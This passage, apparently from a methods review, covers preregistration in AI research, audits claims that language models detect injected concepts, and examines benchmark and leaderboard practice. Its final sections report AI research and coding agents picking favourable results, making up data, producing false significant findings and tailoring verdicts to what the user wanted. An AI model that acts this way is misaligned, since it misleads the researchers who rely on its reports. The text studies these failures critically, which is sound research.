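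The organisers repeated the workshop in 2021 and accepted ten proposals, listed on the event's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*. Reviewers of the results mainly checked whether the authors had made a good-faith attempt to run the experiments. A volume of results followed in 2022. The workshops showed that preregistration could work, but it didn't become normal practice. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals still didn't require it.

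Hofman and colleagues chose a simpler form that needs no reviewers. They watched six PhD students use their template to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, then interviewed them. Several students had trouble committing to details, such as how to fill in missing answers. One later decided a different method would be better but kept to the plan. Five of the six saw benefits in preregistration.

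But when asked what they would do if the test score were disappointing, three of the six participants described steps that involved going back to the test data. Two of them also wanted to keep updating their registered plans. They had just used a template designed to prevent this, so a template may not be enough without training.

Vaccaro revived the idea of preregistration for experiments that treat AI models like human participants, and ran a simulation to show why it is needed. The simulation tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher who reported only selected combinations could have claimed consistent anchoring in three model families.

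### Objections and replies

A common objection to preregistration is that it is too slow for a field where researchers can run an experiment and correct a mistake within days. This is a fair objection to registered reports, since authors must wait for a decision on their proposal. For the 2021 workshop, they submitted proposals on 19 September and received decisions on 22 October. A dated plan doesn't require this wait. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that preregistering added little work to their own projects, partly because the plan becomes a draft of the methods section. But several of Hofman and colleagues' students worried about the time, and *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said that preregistration caused stress and lengthened projects, although they still recommended it.

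In a study like this, the computing for a final test on new data costs little. Sion paid about 75 cents to record the activations for the sealed test. Most of the effort goes into deciding what to test.

Another objection is that much of the best research is exploratory. Gelman and Loken wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say the same of language research, but recommend following a discovery with a registered test on new data. A student of Hofman and colleagues worried that preregistration would have prevented an earlier discovery about language models, then realised that the work had been exploratory and wouldn't have needed it.

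Søgaard and colleagues raise the concern that if registered papers earn more trust, supervisors may steer students away from open-ended work. This could happen, and it is a good reason for journals to keep accepting papers labelled exploratory. Sion discovered through exploration that the probe couldn't read some printed labels, and this finding was probably more useful than the registered result.

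The most serious objection to preregistration is that researchers can look at the data before writing the plan. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates testing two ideas on ten wounded soldiers, then registering only the one that worked. Registering before collecting data would solve this, but they point out that it would allow only one registered study per dataset. Most language researchers reuse existing datasets. That limit is less of a problem for concept injection, because a team can draw 400 new nouns in seconds.

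Researchers who have already seen some results can at least disclose which ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states that its authors had seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks before they registered the plan, but had not yet run the detailed analysis. Readers cannot verify this, but they can give less weight to that model's results.

Researchers who worry that rivals will copy their plan can keep it private until publication and still prove its date. But this makes it easier to hide a failed study, so a registry that eventually publishes every plan is better than a private file.

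Søgaard and colleagues conclude that journals should require preregistration only for confirmatory research where a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal systems. Tests for dangerous capabilities also seem to qualify, and for them a false negative could be just as harmful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also report whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

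## A worked audit: do language models notice injected concepts?

The best-known claim that a language model can notice a change in its own activations comes from Lindsey's study of Claude models. It is a good case for trying out the steps described so far because it came from a sweep, and other teams have since run similar experiments on models that anyone can download. The claim has four parts: some Claude models can tell when a researcher has injected a concept, they can name it, the effect is strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the most capable models do best. The evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

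### The experiment and its results

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey ended the prompt by asking whether the model detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued while the model answered.

The sweep covered strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced roughly evenly through each network. Each combination of model, strength and layer had 50 trials, each with a word drawn at random from a list of 50 that included "dust", "poetry" and "bread". Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought, name the right concept or a closely related one, and make the claim before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a model that has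 already written "bread" could infer from its own text that something is wrong. This sometimes happened at late layers. When "amphitheaters" was injected, for example, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word by accident, and only then reported an injected thought.

| Test on Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Best layer and strength | About 20% success |
| No injection | No claimed detections in 100 trials |
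| Random vectors as large as a concept vector at strength 8 | 9 detections in 100 trials |
| Reworded prompt that invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | 18% detection in 50 trials |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | "Yes" rises from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers hint at the concept |

### Could luck explain the 20%?

If 20% means 10 successes in 50 trials, the Wilson interval is 11% to 33%. To judge whether a search could produce that score by luck, we need a chance rate, and 2% may be too low. The grader accepted closely related concepts, and the word list contains "snow", "frosts" and "avalanches", so a vague report of something cold could match three of the 50 words. If the model claimed a detection on half of the trials and every guess matched three words, the chance rate would be 3%.

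At that rate, a single setting has a probability of about 0.000002 of scoring 10 or more. Testing the four strengths at each of 25 layers would give 100 settings per model. If the settings were independent, the probability that at least one scored 10 or more would be about 0.0002 for one model and about 0.002 for the 900 settings across all nine standard Claude models in the study.

This calculation treats the 50 trials as independent, which they may not be. If the random draws allowed repeats, 50 trials would cover only about 32 different words. In the extreme case where repeats of a word always gave the same result at a given setting, the best of 100 settings would reach 10 out of 50 by luck in about 10% of sweeps. That extreme is unlikely, since the model sampled its answers with some randomness.

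Lindsey also ran something close to a held-out test. With the best layer and strength 2 fixed, Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 on five new lists of 50 concepts each: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Only a handful of these words were in the original list. The model succeeded on some concepts in every category and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Settings that worked only by chance on the original words would have no advantage on new ones, so the search alone doesn't explain the finding.

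The search may still have inflated the rate a little. Strengths 2 and 4 did about equally well, and picking the better of two equally good settings adds about 3 percentage points to the measured rate on average, so the true rate might be nearer 17%. The new lists give a fairer estimate for the kinds of concept they cover.

Lindsey could also measure the chance rate instead of assuming it is 3%, by running the maximum test on the existing answers and having the same lenient grader judge the shuffled pairs.

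### Does an injection just push the model towards "yes"?

Even with luck ruled out, an injection could simply bias the model towards "yes", after which the vector would supply the word for the concept. Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", half of them factual and half about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The injections didn't increase the number of "yes" answers.

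A smaller model behaved differently. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected ten concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at 8 layers and 5 strengths while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected anything. Instead of counting answers, they measured how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no", in units called logits. If the preference is x, then

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

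Without an injection, x was −3.96, a probability of about 2%. The strongest injection at the first layer raised x by 3.19. When the researchers subtracted the model's usual preference for "no", this looked like 97.3% accuracy at detecting injections, where guessing would give 50%. But the same injection raised x by 3.22 on questions whose answer is obviously "no", such as whether the Earth is flat or whether 1 + 1 = 3.

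Across the 40 settings, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999, and Hahami and colleagues concluded that a general shift towards "yes" entirely explains the apparent detection. The correlation alone can't support this. It would have been 1 even if the injection had raised "yes" twice as much on the detection question as on the others at every setting, and that extra increase would have been evidence of detection. The difference between the two increases is better evidence. It averaged −0.01 logits and varied by only about 0.03, which supports their conclusion for this model and these prompts. However, it is surprising that the injection affected such different questions so similarly, so the comparison is worth repeating with independent code and more varied questions.

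The result also provides little evidence about the layers that matter most in Claude. Hahami and colleagues gave every vector the same length and used the same five strengths throughout the network. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so the injections were probably much weaker relative to the activations in later layers. At every strength, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of chance from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

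Their use of logits does, however, show how much the model's certainty could matter in Lindsey's control.

| Preference before the push | "Yes" before | "Yes" after a push of 3.2 logits |
|---|---|---|
| −3.96 | 1.9% | 32% |
| −7 | 0.09% | 2.2% |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

If Opus 4.1 is much surer of its answers to the control questions than of its answer to the detection question, a general push toward "yes" could produce many false detections but hardly any wrong answers to the control questions. The 100 trials without an injection don't settle this, because they are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Measuring the model's logits for both kinds of question would settle it.

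### Controls that are harder to pass

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used control questions with different levels of certainty. They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could detect one only through what remained in its stored activations.

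With a short, accurate description of the procedure, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. They compared these shifts with the shifts on four kinds of control question. The table gives the largest shift for each kind under the accurate description.

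| Kind of question | Example | Number of questions | Largest shift in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly no | Are you a human? | 16 | Under 0.2 points |
| Clearly yes | Is the Earth a planet? | 8 | Under 0.2 points |
| No agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 6 | 8.0 points |
| Answer is no, but the model is unsure | Do snakes have eyelids? | 4 | 25.8 points |
| The injection question | Do you detect an injected thought? | 1 | 39.1 points |

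The snake question and its companions show that injections have a general effect on answers, though the first two rows alone would have suggested otherwise. With some of the documents, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the injection question. This is the most relevant comparison, but it rests on only four questions, and a stronger study would use dozens.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size. Over 16 combinations of wording and document, random vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. But a random vector is also an injection, and a model that could detect any injection should say "yes" to it. The result therefore suggests sensitivity to meaningful directions more than a general ability to notice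 tampering. Lindsey's 9 detections in 100 trials with random vectors were likewise correct answers, though it is puzzling that they needed such large vectors.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* covers 821 concepts and two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%, averaged over injection strengths. Neither model claimed a detection in trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so Qwen's true false-positive rate could be almost 10%. The paper tests whether detection rates are above zero by treating each layer as an independent observation, which isn't valid.

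The researchers wrote controls that closely resembled the original prompt, including its promise of a 50% chance of an injection:

- **Another model.** They showed the model a transcript and asked whether someone had injected a thought into the other model in it. At many layers, the injected model said "yes" about as often as when they asked about itself.
- **Hands.** They said they might give the model the feeling of having hands. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen reported hands it could feel in 29% of coherent answers.
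- **A cow.** They asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, Qwen said "yes" 16.3% of the time, compared with never when there was no injection.

So a good part of the apparent detection is a tendency to agree with strange claims in this format. The researchers argue that some real detection remains, because at certain layers the model said "yes" more often about its own injected thoughts than in any of these controls. They chose those layers partly because the "yes" rate for the other model was low there, which exaggerates the gap with that control. The comparisons with the questions about hands and cows are fairer, because the researchers didn't use those answers to choose the layers.

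An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between the model's answers about itself and about another model as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. The researchers then noticed that the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about the model itself into an equally long prompt, detection at early layers dropped in the same way. They withdrew their interpretation and explained why in an appendix. A gap often remained when the prompt about another model was short, but it depended so much on wording that they no longer put much weight on it. An unintended difference between prompts can invalidate a comparison even when it covers hundreds of concepts.

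### Why a simple push doesn't explain everything

In the two large models, the evidence is against a uniform push toward "yes" like the one Hahami and colleagues found. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* uses a method called the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Even when the model denied detecting an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On unrelated questions with an obvious answer of "no", the injection mostly left the ratio unchanged or lowered it. Because the comparison uses these ratios instead of the model's final answers, it largely avoids the problem that confident answers hide small shifts.

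*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests a related explanation in Gemma3-27B, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If one direction were responsible, injecting the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, might trigger a detection, but injecting B − A would push the opposite way and shouldn't. Both injections triggered a detection in 23.3% of cases for pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and in 3.2% for pairs it usually missed. A single "yes" direction can't explain why both injections would trigger a detection, although it could still contribute.

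The prompt might also encourage a model injected with "bread" to claim a detection, if saying "yes" is the only way it can talk about bread. Lindsey's reworded prompt removed this incentive by letting the model talk about a concept of its choice whether or not it claimed a detection, and the detection rate was still 18%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* confirms this in two other models. It also tests a prompt that rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept, and the models still made detections without false positives.

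None of these experiments shows that the model distinguishes a change to its activations from an unusual input. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe a critique by Singh and colleagues, who found that models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a matched change to the input text. Both may produce a general signal that something is unusual. If so, the model is responding to a real change, but "I detect an injected thought" would be a guess about the cause, encouraged by a prompt that has just suggested it.

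Asking a question without a yes-or-no answer also avoids a general push towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. At layer 2 and strength 5, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. These figures are the best from 77 and 60 settings respectively, but each is based on hundreds of trials, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. The effect disappeared when they injected the vector in the later layers.

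A comparison with a neutral question, such as "Pick any sentence," is still missing. Hahami and colleagues found that right after an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer shifted their attention to the injected sentence. The model may give the number of whichever sentence attracts the most attention. If it also picked the injected sentence when the prompt didn't mention injections, its accuracy would be little evidence that it can report on its own state.

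### Does the model know which concept it was?

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the concept, and the two may work differently. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of coherent answers at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The paper concludes that the models can detect that something has happened but can't identify what it was.

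Part of the argument for this conclusion is circular. The researchers point out that the wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concepts. But their grading prompt told the grader to be very lenient and to mark a guess wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. A near miss such as "hamburger" for "food" therefore counted as correct, and the wrong guesses were unrelated because of how the grader sorted them. To test the conclusion properly, the researchers would need to score how close every guess is to the injected concept, including the correct guesses, and compare the scores with those for shuffled concepts.

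Lenient grading also raises the chance rate. The 821 concepts include "banana", "cherry", "lemon" and "fruit", and the grader would probably accept "apple" for all of them. At the weakest layers, only about 1% of answers were graded correct, and these may all have been chance matches.

The paper's other experiments provide better evidence. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, Qwen detected it nearly as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections at layer 50 and beyond. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, after about 43 words compared with about 12 for injections at layer 35. It looks as though the model often answers "yes" first, and the continuing injection then steers it towards the concept's name. The injection also continued throughout the answer in Lindsey's main experiment, so the same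 could be true of Claude.

In another experiment, the researchers put the injected concept's name into the conversation as the model's previous reply, so the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. This improved naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. They take this as more evidence that naming and detection are separate, but the model could have read the name from the conversation. They could have tested this by making the reply a different word from the injected concept and checking which one the model named.

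Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the steering before asking which concept they had injected, and had the model choose a number from a shuffled list of nine. A leftover urge to say "bread" wouldn't help it choose the right number. Using the logit lens near the end of the network, with the accurate description and the document about introspection, they found that the model recovered some concepts and not others:

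| Injected concept | Correct answers | How often the model gave this answer overall |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The 99.7% for "programming" overstates how well the model identified that concept, because the model also gave that answer for many other concepts. Averaging over all nine concepts removes this problem. If the model's answers didn't depend on the injection, the average would be exactly one in nine, or about 11%, however often it gave each answer. The actual average was about 30%, so the activations carry some information about which concept was injected. But nine hand-picked concepts are too few to show how often this works for concepts in general. The researchers also accept that they have shown that the injected information persists, not that the model recognises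 it as an injection.

Lindsey also has evidence that the injected concept matters, from a test that doesn't depend on the model claiming to detect anything. Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations before the forced answer, the model more often said that it had meant it and invented a reason. Comparisons with randomly chosen other concepts, and with injections made after the forced answer, suggest that both the concept and the timing matter. The test doesn't show whether an injection differs from an ordinary hint, which Lindsey could check by mentioning bread in the earlier text.

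### Is there a special layer?

In Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey points out that each vector came from the layer it was injected into. The peak could therefore mean that this layer produces the clearest vectors, or that the layers after it are good at detecting them. Taking a vector from one layer and injecting it at others would help separate these explanations.

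With 50 trials per layer, a score of 10 isn't significantly better than a score of 6, so the exact position of the peak is also uncertain. The combined score may also put the peak somewhere between the best layer for detection and the best layer for naming. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that detection in Qwen3-235B was highest at layer 30 and naming at layer 70. Different tasks also peak at different layers within one model, so there is little support for the idea of one layer for introspection. In Opus 4.1, injections had the most effect on the forced-answer experiment slightly over halfway through the model's layers.

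In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers sensibly kept the layer setting that did best in Gemma3-27B for most of their experiments instead of searching again each time. But they also chose Gemma because it did best among open models of similar size, so its detection rate is a poor guide to what a typical model of that size can do. Comparisons within Gemma at the fixed setting don't have this problem.

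The Llama results in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* have a similar weakness. The researchers tried nine injection strengths and kept four for the main analysis. To be kept, a strength had to reach a detection rate of at least 25% at its best layer, among other conditions, so the main results left out any strength with low detection rates at every layer. An appendix reports the lower strengths, where detection was much less common.

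### Do more capable models do better?

Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable of the nine standard models in Lindsey's study, and they had the highest success rates. If the ranking were random, the two most capable models would have a 1 in 36 (2.8%) chance of taking the top two places. But the two are closely related, so it may be fairer to count them as one model out of eight, which makes the chance 1 in 8. Among the other models, Lindsey found no strong link between capability and success.

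Comparing each model at its own best setting adds some noise, but the comparison probably didn't create the lead. As in the example sweep, a model with a true rate of 2% at every setting would score about 8% on average at its best setting, while a model with one clear peak of 20% would have its score barely inflated. The search therefore narrows the gap by making weak models look better, but it also makes the order of the weaker models unreliable.

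A bigger problem is that the success rate also depends on how willing a model is to report anything unusual. Lindsey tested versions of the models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of them claimed injections that hadn't happened. Models trained only to predict text did no better than chance. The same was true of Gemma in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Before further training, it claimed an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one.

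When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusals from the trained Gemma, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The removal did not make the model larger or more intelligent, so a difference of 10 or 20 points between two Claude models could easily come from how Anthropic trained them to talk about themselves.

The choice of prompt can even reverse a comparison. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested three models with and without the document about introspection. The table shows the average of each model's accuracy on trials with an injection and its accuracy on trials without one, so guessing gives 50%.

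| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama looks best without the document but comes last with it, because it then claims an injection on 97% of the trials that don't have one. A team that tried only one prompt could have published either ranking. These researchers published all 24 combinations of wording and document, so readers can see how much the result depends on the prompt.

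They also tested whether prompts that improve detection improve identification. In the smallest model, the correlation across the 24 combinations was 0.68 (p = 0.007, from shuffling whole wordings and whole documents). In the two larger models, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant. If they had tested only the smallest model, they might have concluded that detection and identification depend on the same ability in language models generally.

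### The state of the evidence

| Claim | Evidence for it | Test still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** some models notice an injection | Fairly strong that injections change the answer in a way luck and a uniform push towards "yes" can't explain. Weak that the model recognises an injection as such | In Claude, logits for many control questions about which the model is equally unsure. In all models, a comparison with matched changes to the text |
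| **Identification:** they can name the concept | Moderate. Activations carry information about some concepts after the injection stops, but continued steering probably supplies many of the names | Blind grading against shuffled concepts, with the injection stopped before the answer, on hundreds of new words |
| **Location:** the ability depends on a layer about two-thirds of the way through | Weak. The peak is clear in Opus 4.1, but it moves with the task and the model | Vectors taken from one layer and injected at others, with detection and naming scored separately on new words |
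| **Trend:** more capable models do better | Weak. The two best models are close relatives, and training and prompts have large effects | Many models that differ in size but share the same training, each given the same search and then tested on new words |

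## What audits of published AI research have found

In May 2026, Lin and Liu reported that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. That count comes from abstracts, so it adds little to their smaller audit of 10 papers, which drew on the main texts and also found none. But one person did all the coding, and the papers were chosen to cover different methods. Even if a random sample of 10 had none, up to 26% of all papers could still have such a section.

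The 10-paper audit found that in 5 papers, researchers treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so. For example, a researcher might copy a component's activations from one run into another, see the answer change, and conclude that the component normally produces that answer. This follows only if the copying doesn't also switch on some other pathway that the model wouldn't otherwise use. None of the 10 papers included a test that could have proved its causal claim wrong, though 3 included checks of how sensitive their results were.

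Two people independently coded the abstracts of the 30 papers. They agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions, or 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They also disagreed about which papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, so the count is 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a further sign that researchers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could also mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little to judge.

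Neither audit recorded whether researchers had corrected for searching over layers, strengths or prompts, so the audits can't show how many interpretability findings are chance results from the best-scoring of many settings.

### Benchmark papers

A much larger review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), did count statistical tests. It found that only 16.0% of 445 papers introducing benchmarks for language models used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean, Kearns and colleagues selected the papers from 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and had 29 experts read the rest.

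Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale like the one above, so the 16.0% is approximate. The reviewers did not calculate how many comparisons would have failed a statistical test. When two models differ by 30 points on thousands of questions, a test would not change the conclusion. But readers of the other 84% of papers have to work out for themselves which differences could be due to chance.

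Bean and colleagues also found problems that a margin of error would not have fixed. A margin of error describes how much a score would vary with new questions of the same kind, but only 17.1% of the papers drew any questions at random from a defined set. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be available. For example, an exam that bans calculators will use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions is little evidence of how it handles larger numbers, however narrow the margin. In 40.7% of the papers, the only metric was exact match, which is at the centre of the dispute over emergent abilities.

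### Private testing on a leaderboard

Developers can sometimes see their results on a public leaderboard before anyone else and choose which to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified companies with anonymous models on Chatbot Arena, using about 5,800 comparisons collected between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 such models leading up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and the study found none from academic laboratories. The Arena didn't require developers to publish these models' scores.

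The researchers never saw those scores, so they couldn't measure how much selection raised Meta's published result. Their simulation gives two estimates that are hard to reconcile. One is that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and the other is that testing 20 raises it by about 50.

A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would add less than either. The two identical models that the researchers entered had margins of error of around 20 points, so their standard errors were about 10. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high on average, or less if their errors were correlated. Any further gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. A developer that published only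 the higher-scoring version would benefit from both luck and any real difference between the two.

Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose that they had entered its models. They recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

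### Conclusions that depend on the annotator

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text, for example to judge whether a party manifesto takes a right-wing position on the economy. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 models and several wordings of each prompt to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are further to the right than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half.

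Those are the error rates for someone who picks a reasonable model and prompt without looking at the results. Someone who searches for a particular answer can produce errors far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a false positive. Of the hypotheses with an effect, 98.1% had at least one combination that missed it, and 68.3% had at least one that gave a significant effect in the wrong direction.

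Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in error risk, so no style of prompt is much safer than another on average. A misleading combination of settings was still easy to find, because a searcher needs only one that happens to give the desired result.

The 31% figure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Baumann and colleagues counted an effect as real if the human labels gave a p-value below 0.05. If human labels gave p = 0.06 and a model's labels gave p = 0.04, that counted as an error, although the two results hardly differ. This may partly explain why error rates approached 70% for results close to the threshold, but it can't explain significant effects in the wrong direction.

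Human labels were the best protection against false positives. With only 100 of them and no AI labels, about 10% of true nulls tested as significant, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and AI labels without a correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate, but could raise the share of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. Of 93 papers about using language models for labelling, 85 recommended it, and 48 of those 85 disregarded validation. Thomas and colleagues proposed committing in advance to run the deciding test on the next model released, which would at least stop a researcher from choosing the annotator by its results.

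### AI systems that pick favourable results

AI systems now carry out whole studies, including choosing which result to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, and used it to test two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems produce several candidate experiments, then score them to decide which to pursue or report.

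Machine-learning researchers normally use validation data to choose between models and save the test data for a final measurement. To find out whether the systems followed this practice, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects. At first, the candidate with the best training and validation results in each project also had the best test result. The researchers then reversed the test results, so that this candidate had the worst one. They asked each system to choose a candidate ten times per project.

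| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Nobody had told the systems to favour good test results, but The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-ranked candidate in 98 of 200 choices when that candidate had the best test score. The significance tests treat the 200 choices as independent, although they come from only 20 projects. This hardly matters here, because the 98 choices must have come from at least 10 different projects.

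It can be sensible to distrust a candidate that does well in training but badly on the test. But if researchers use test scores to choose a candidate and then report the same score as its result, that score tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Luo and colleagues also flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, which should have limited test accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97% or more in 4 of 20 runs. It had used a subset of the data or made up its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this. The researchers found no sign that The AI Scientist v2 or Agent Laboratory chose whichever of two metrics made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first.

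Newer and more capable agents also select their results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents data from an imaginary trial of an employment programme and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". The programme had no effect on any outcome, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. Luna also reported one 97% of the time on data from three real studies, after the researchers had shuffled the treatment or invented one.

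The data covered nine outcomes measured at two times, giving 18 possible tests. If those tests were independent, picking the best one would give a significant result 60% of the time, which is enough to explain Opus's rate. Reaching 98% by luck would take about 76 independent tests, so Luna must also have varied other choices, such as which participants to include.

The individual analyses were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' finished programs on new data with no effect, only about 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The false positives came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data. The instructions encouraged this by asking for a compelling finding, although they also told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but they had used the data to decide which tests to count.

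An agent can also mislead without changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 runs each. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 10% of runs that it does. When the instructions asked for results that supported the hypothesis, the figure rose to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. The agent mostly did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Telling the agents that the researcher held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts.

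In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a similar instruction lowered accuracy on tasks where data or code was missing and the right answer was to point this out. Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70%, and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Their accuracy over all tasks stayed the same or improved, so the overall scores did not show the drop.

### Cheap searches and full logs

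According to Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had adopted coding agents. These agents search widely by default. In an immigration study, Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run, compared with about 16 per team in a random sample of human teams. Every run also went beyond the agent's own plan.

Experiments on AI models are easy to repeat. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments also let researchers choose the questions and metrics, which ordinary benchmarks fix. Concept injection experiments leave these choices open as well.

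A larger search is not much of a problem if readers know its size. If an agent extends the example sweep from 100 settings to 10,000, still with 50 concepts each, the score needed for significance rises only from 6 to 9 out of 50, and a model with a strong capability would easily pass. But if the agent reports only 100 of the settings, readers will apply the threshold of 6. If the settings are independent, a model with no capability scores at least 6 on one or more of the 10,000 settings more than 99% of the time.

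AI agents can easily keep a complete record of their work, which people rarely do. Luo and colleagues tested whether such records help detect errors. They had a language model check AI-generated research for four kinds of error, with the error present in half the cases. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 67% of cases of selectively reported test results, up from 32% with the paper alone.

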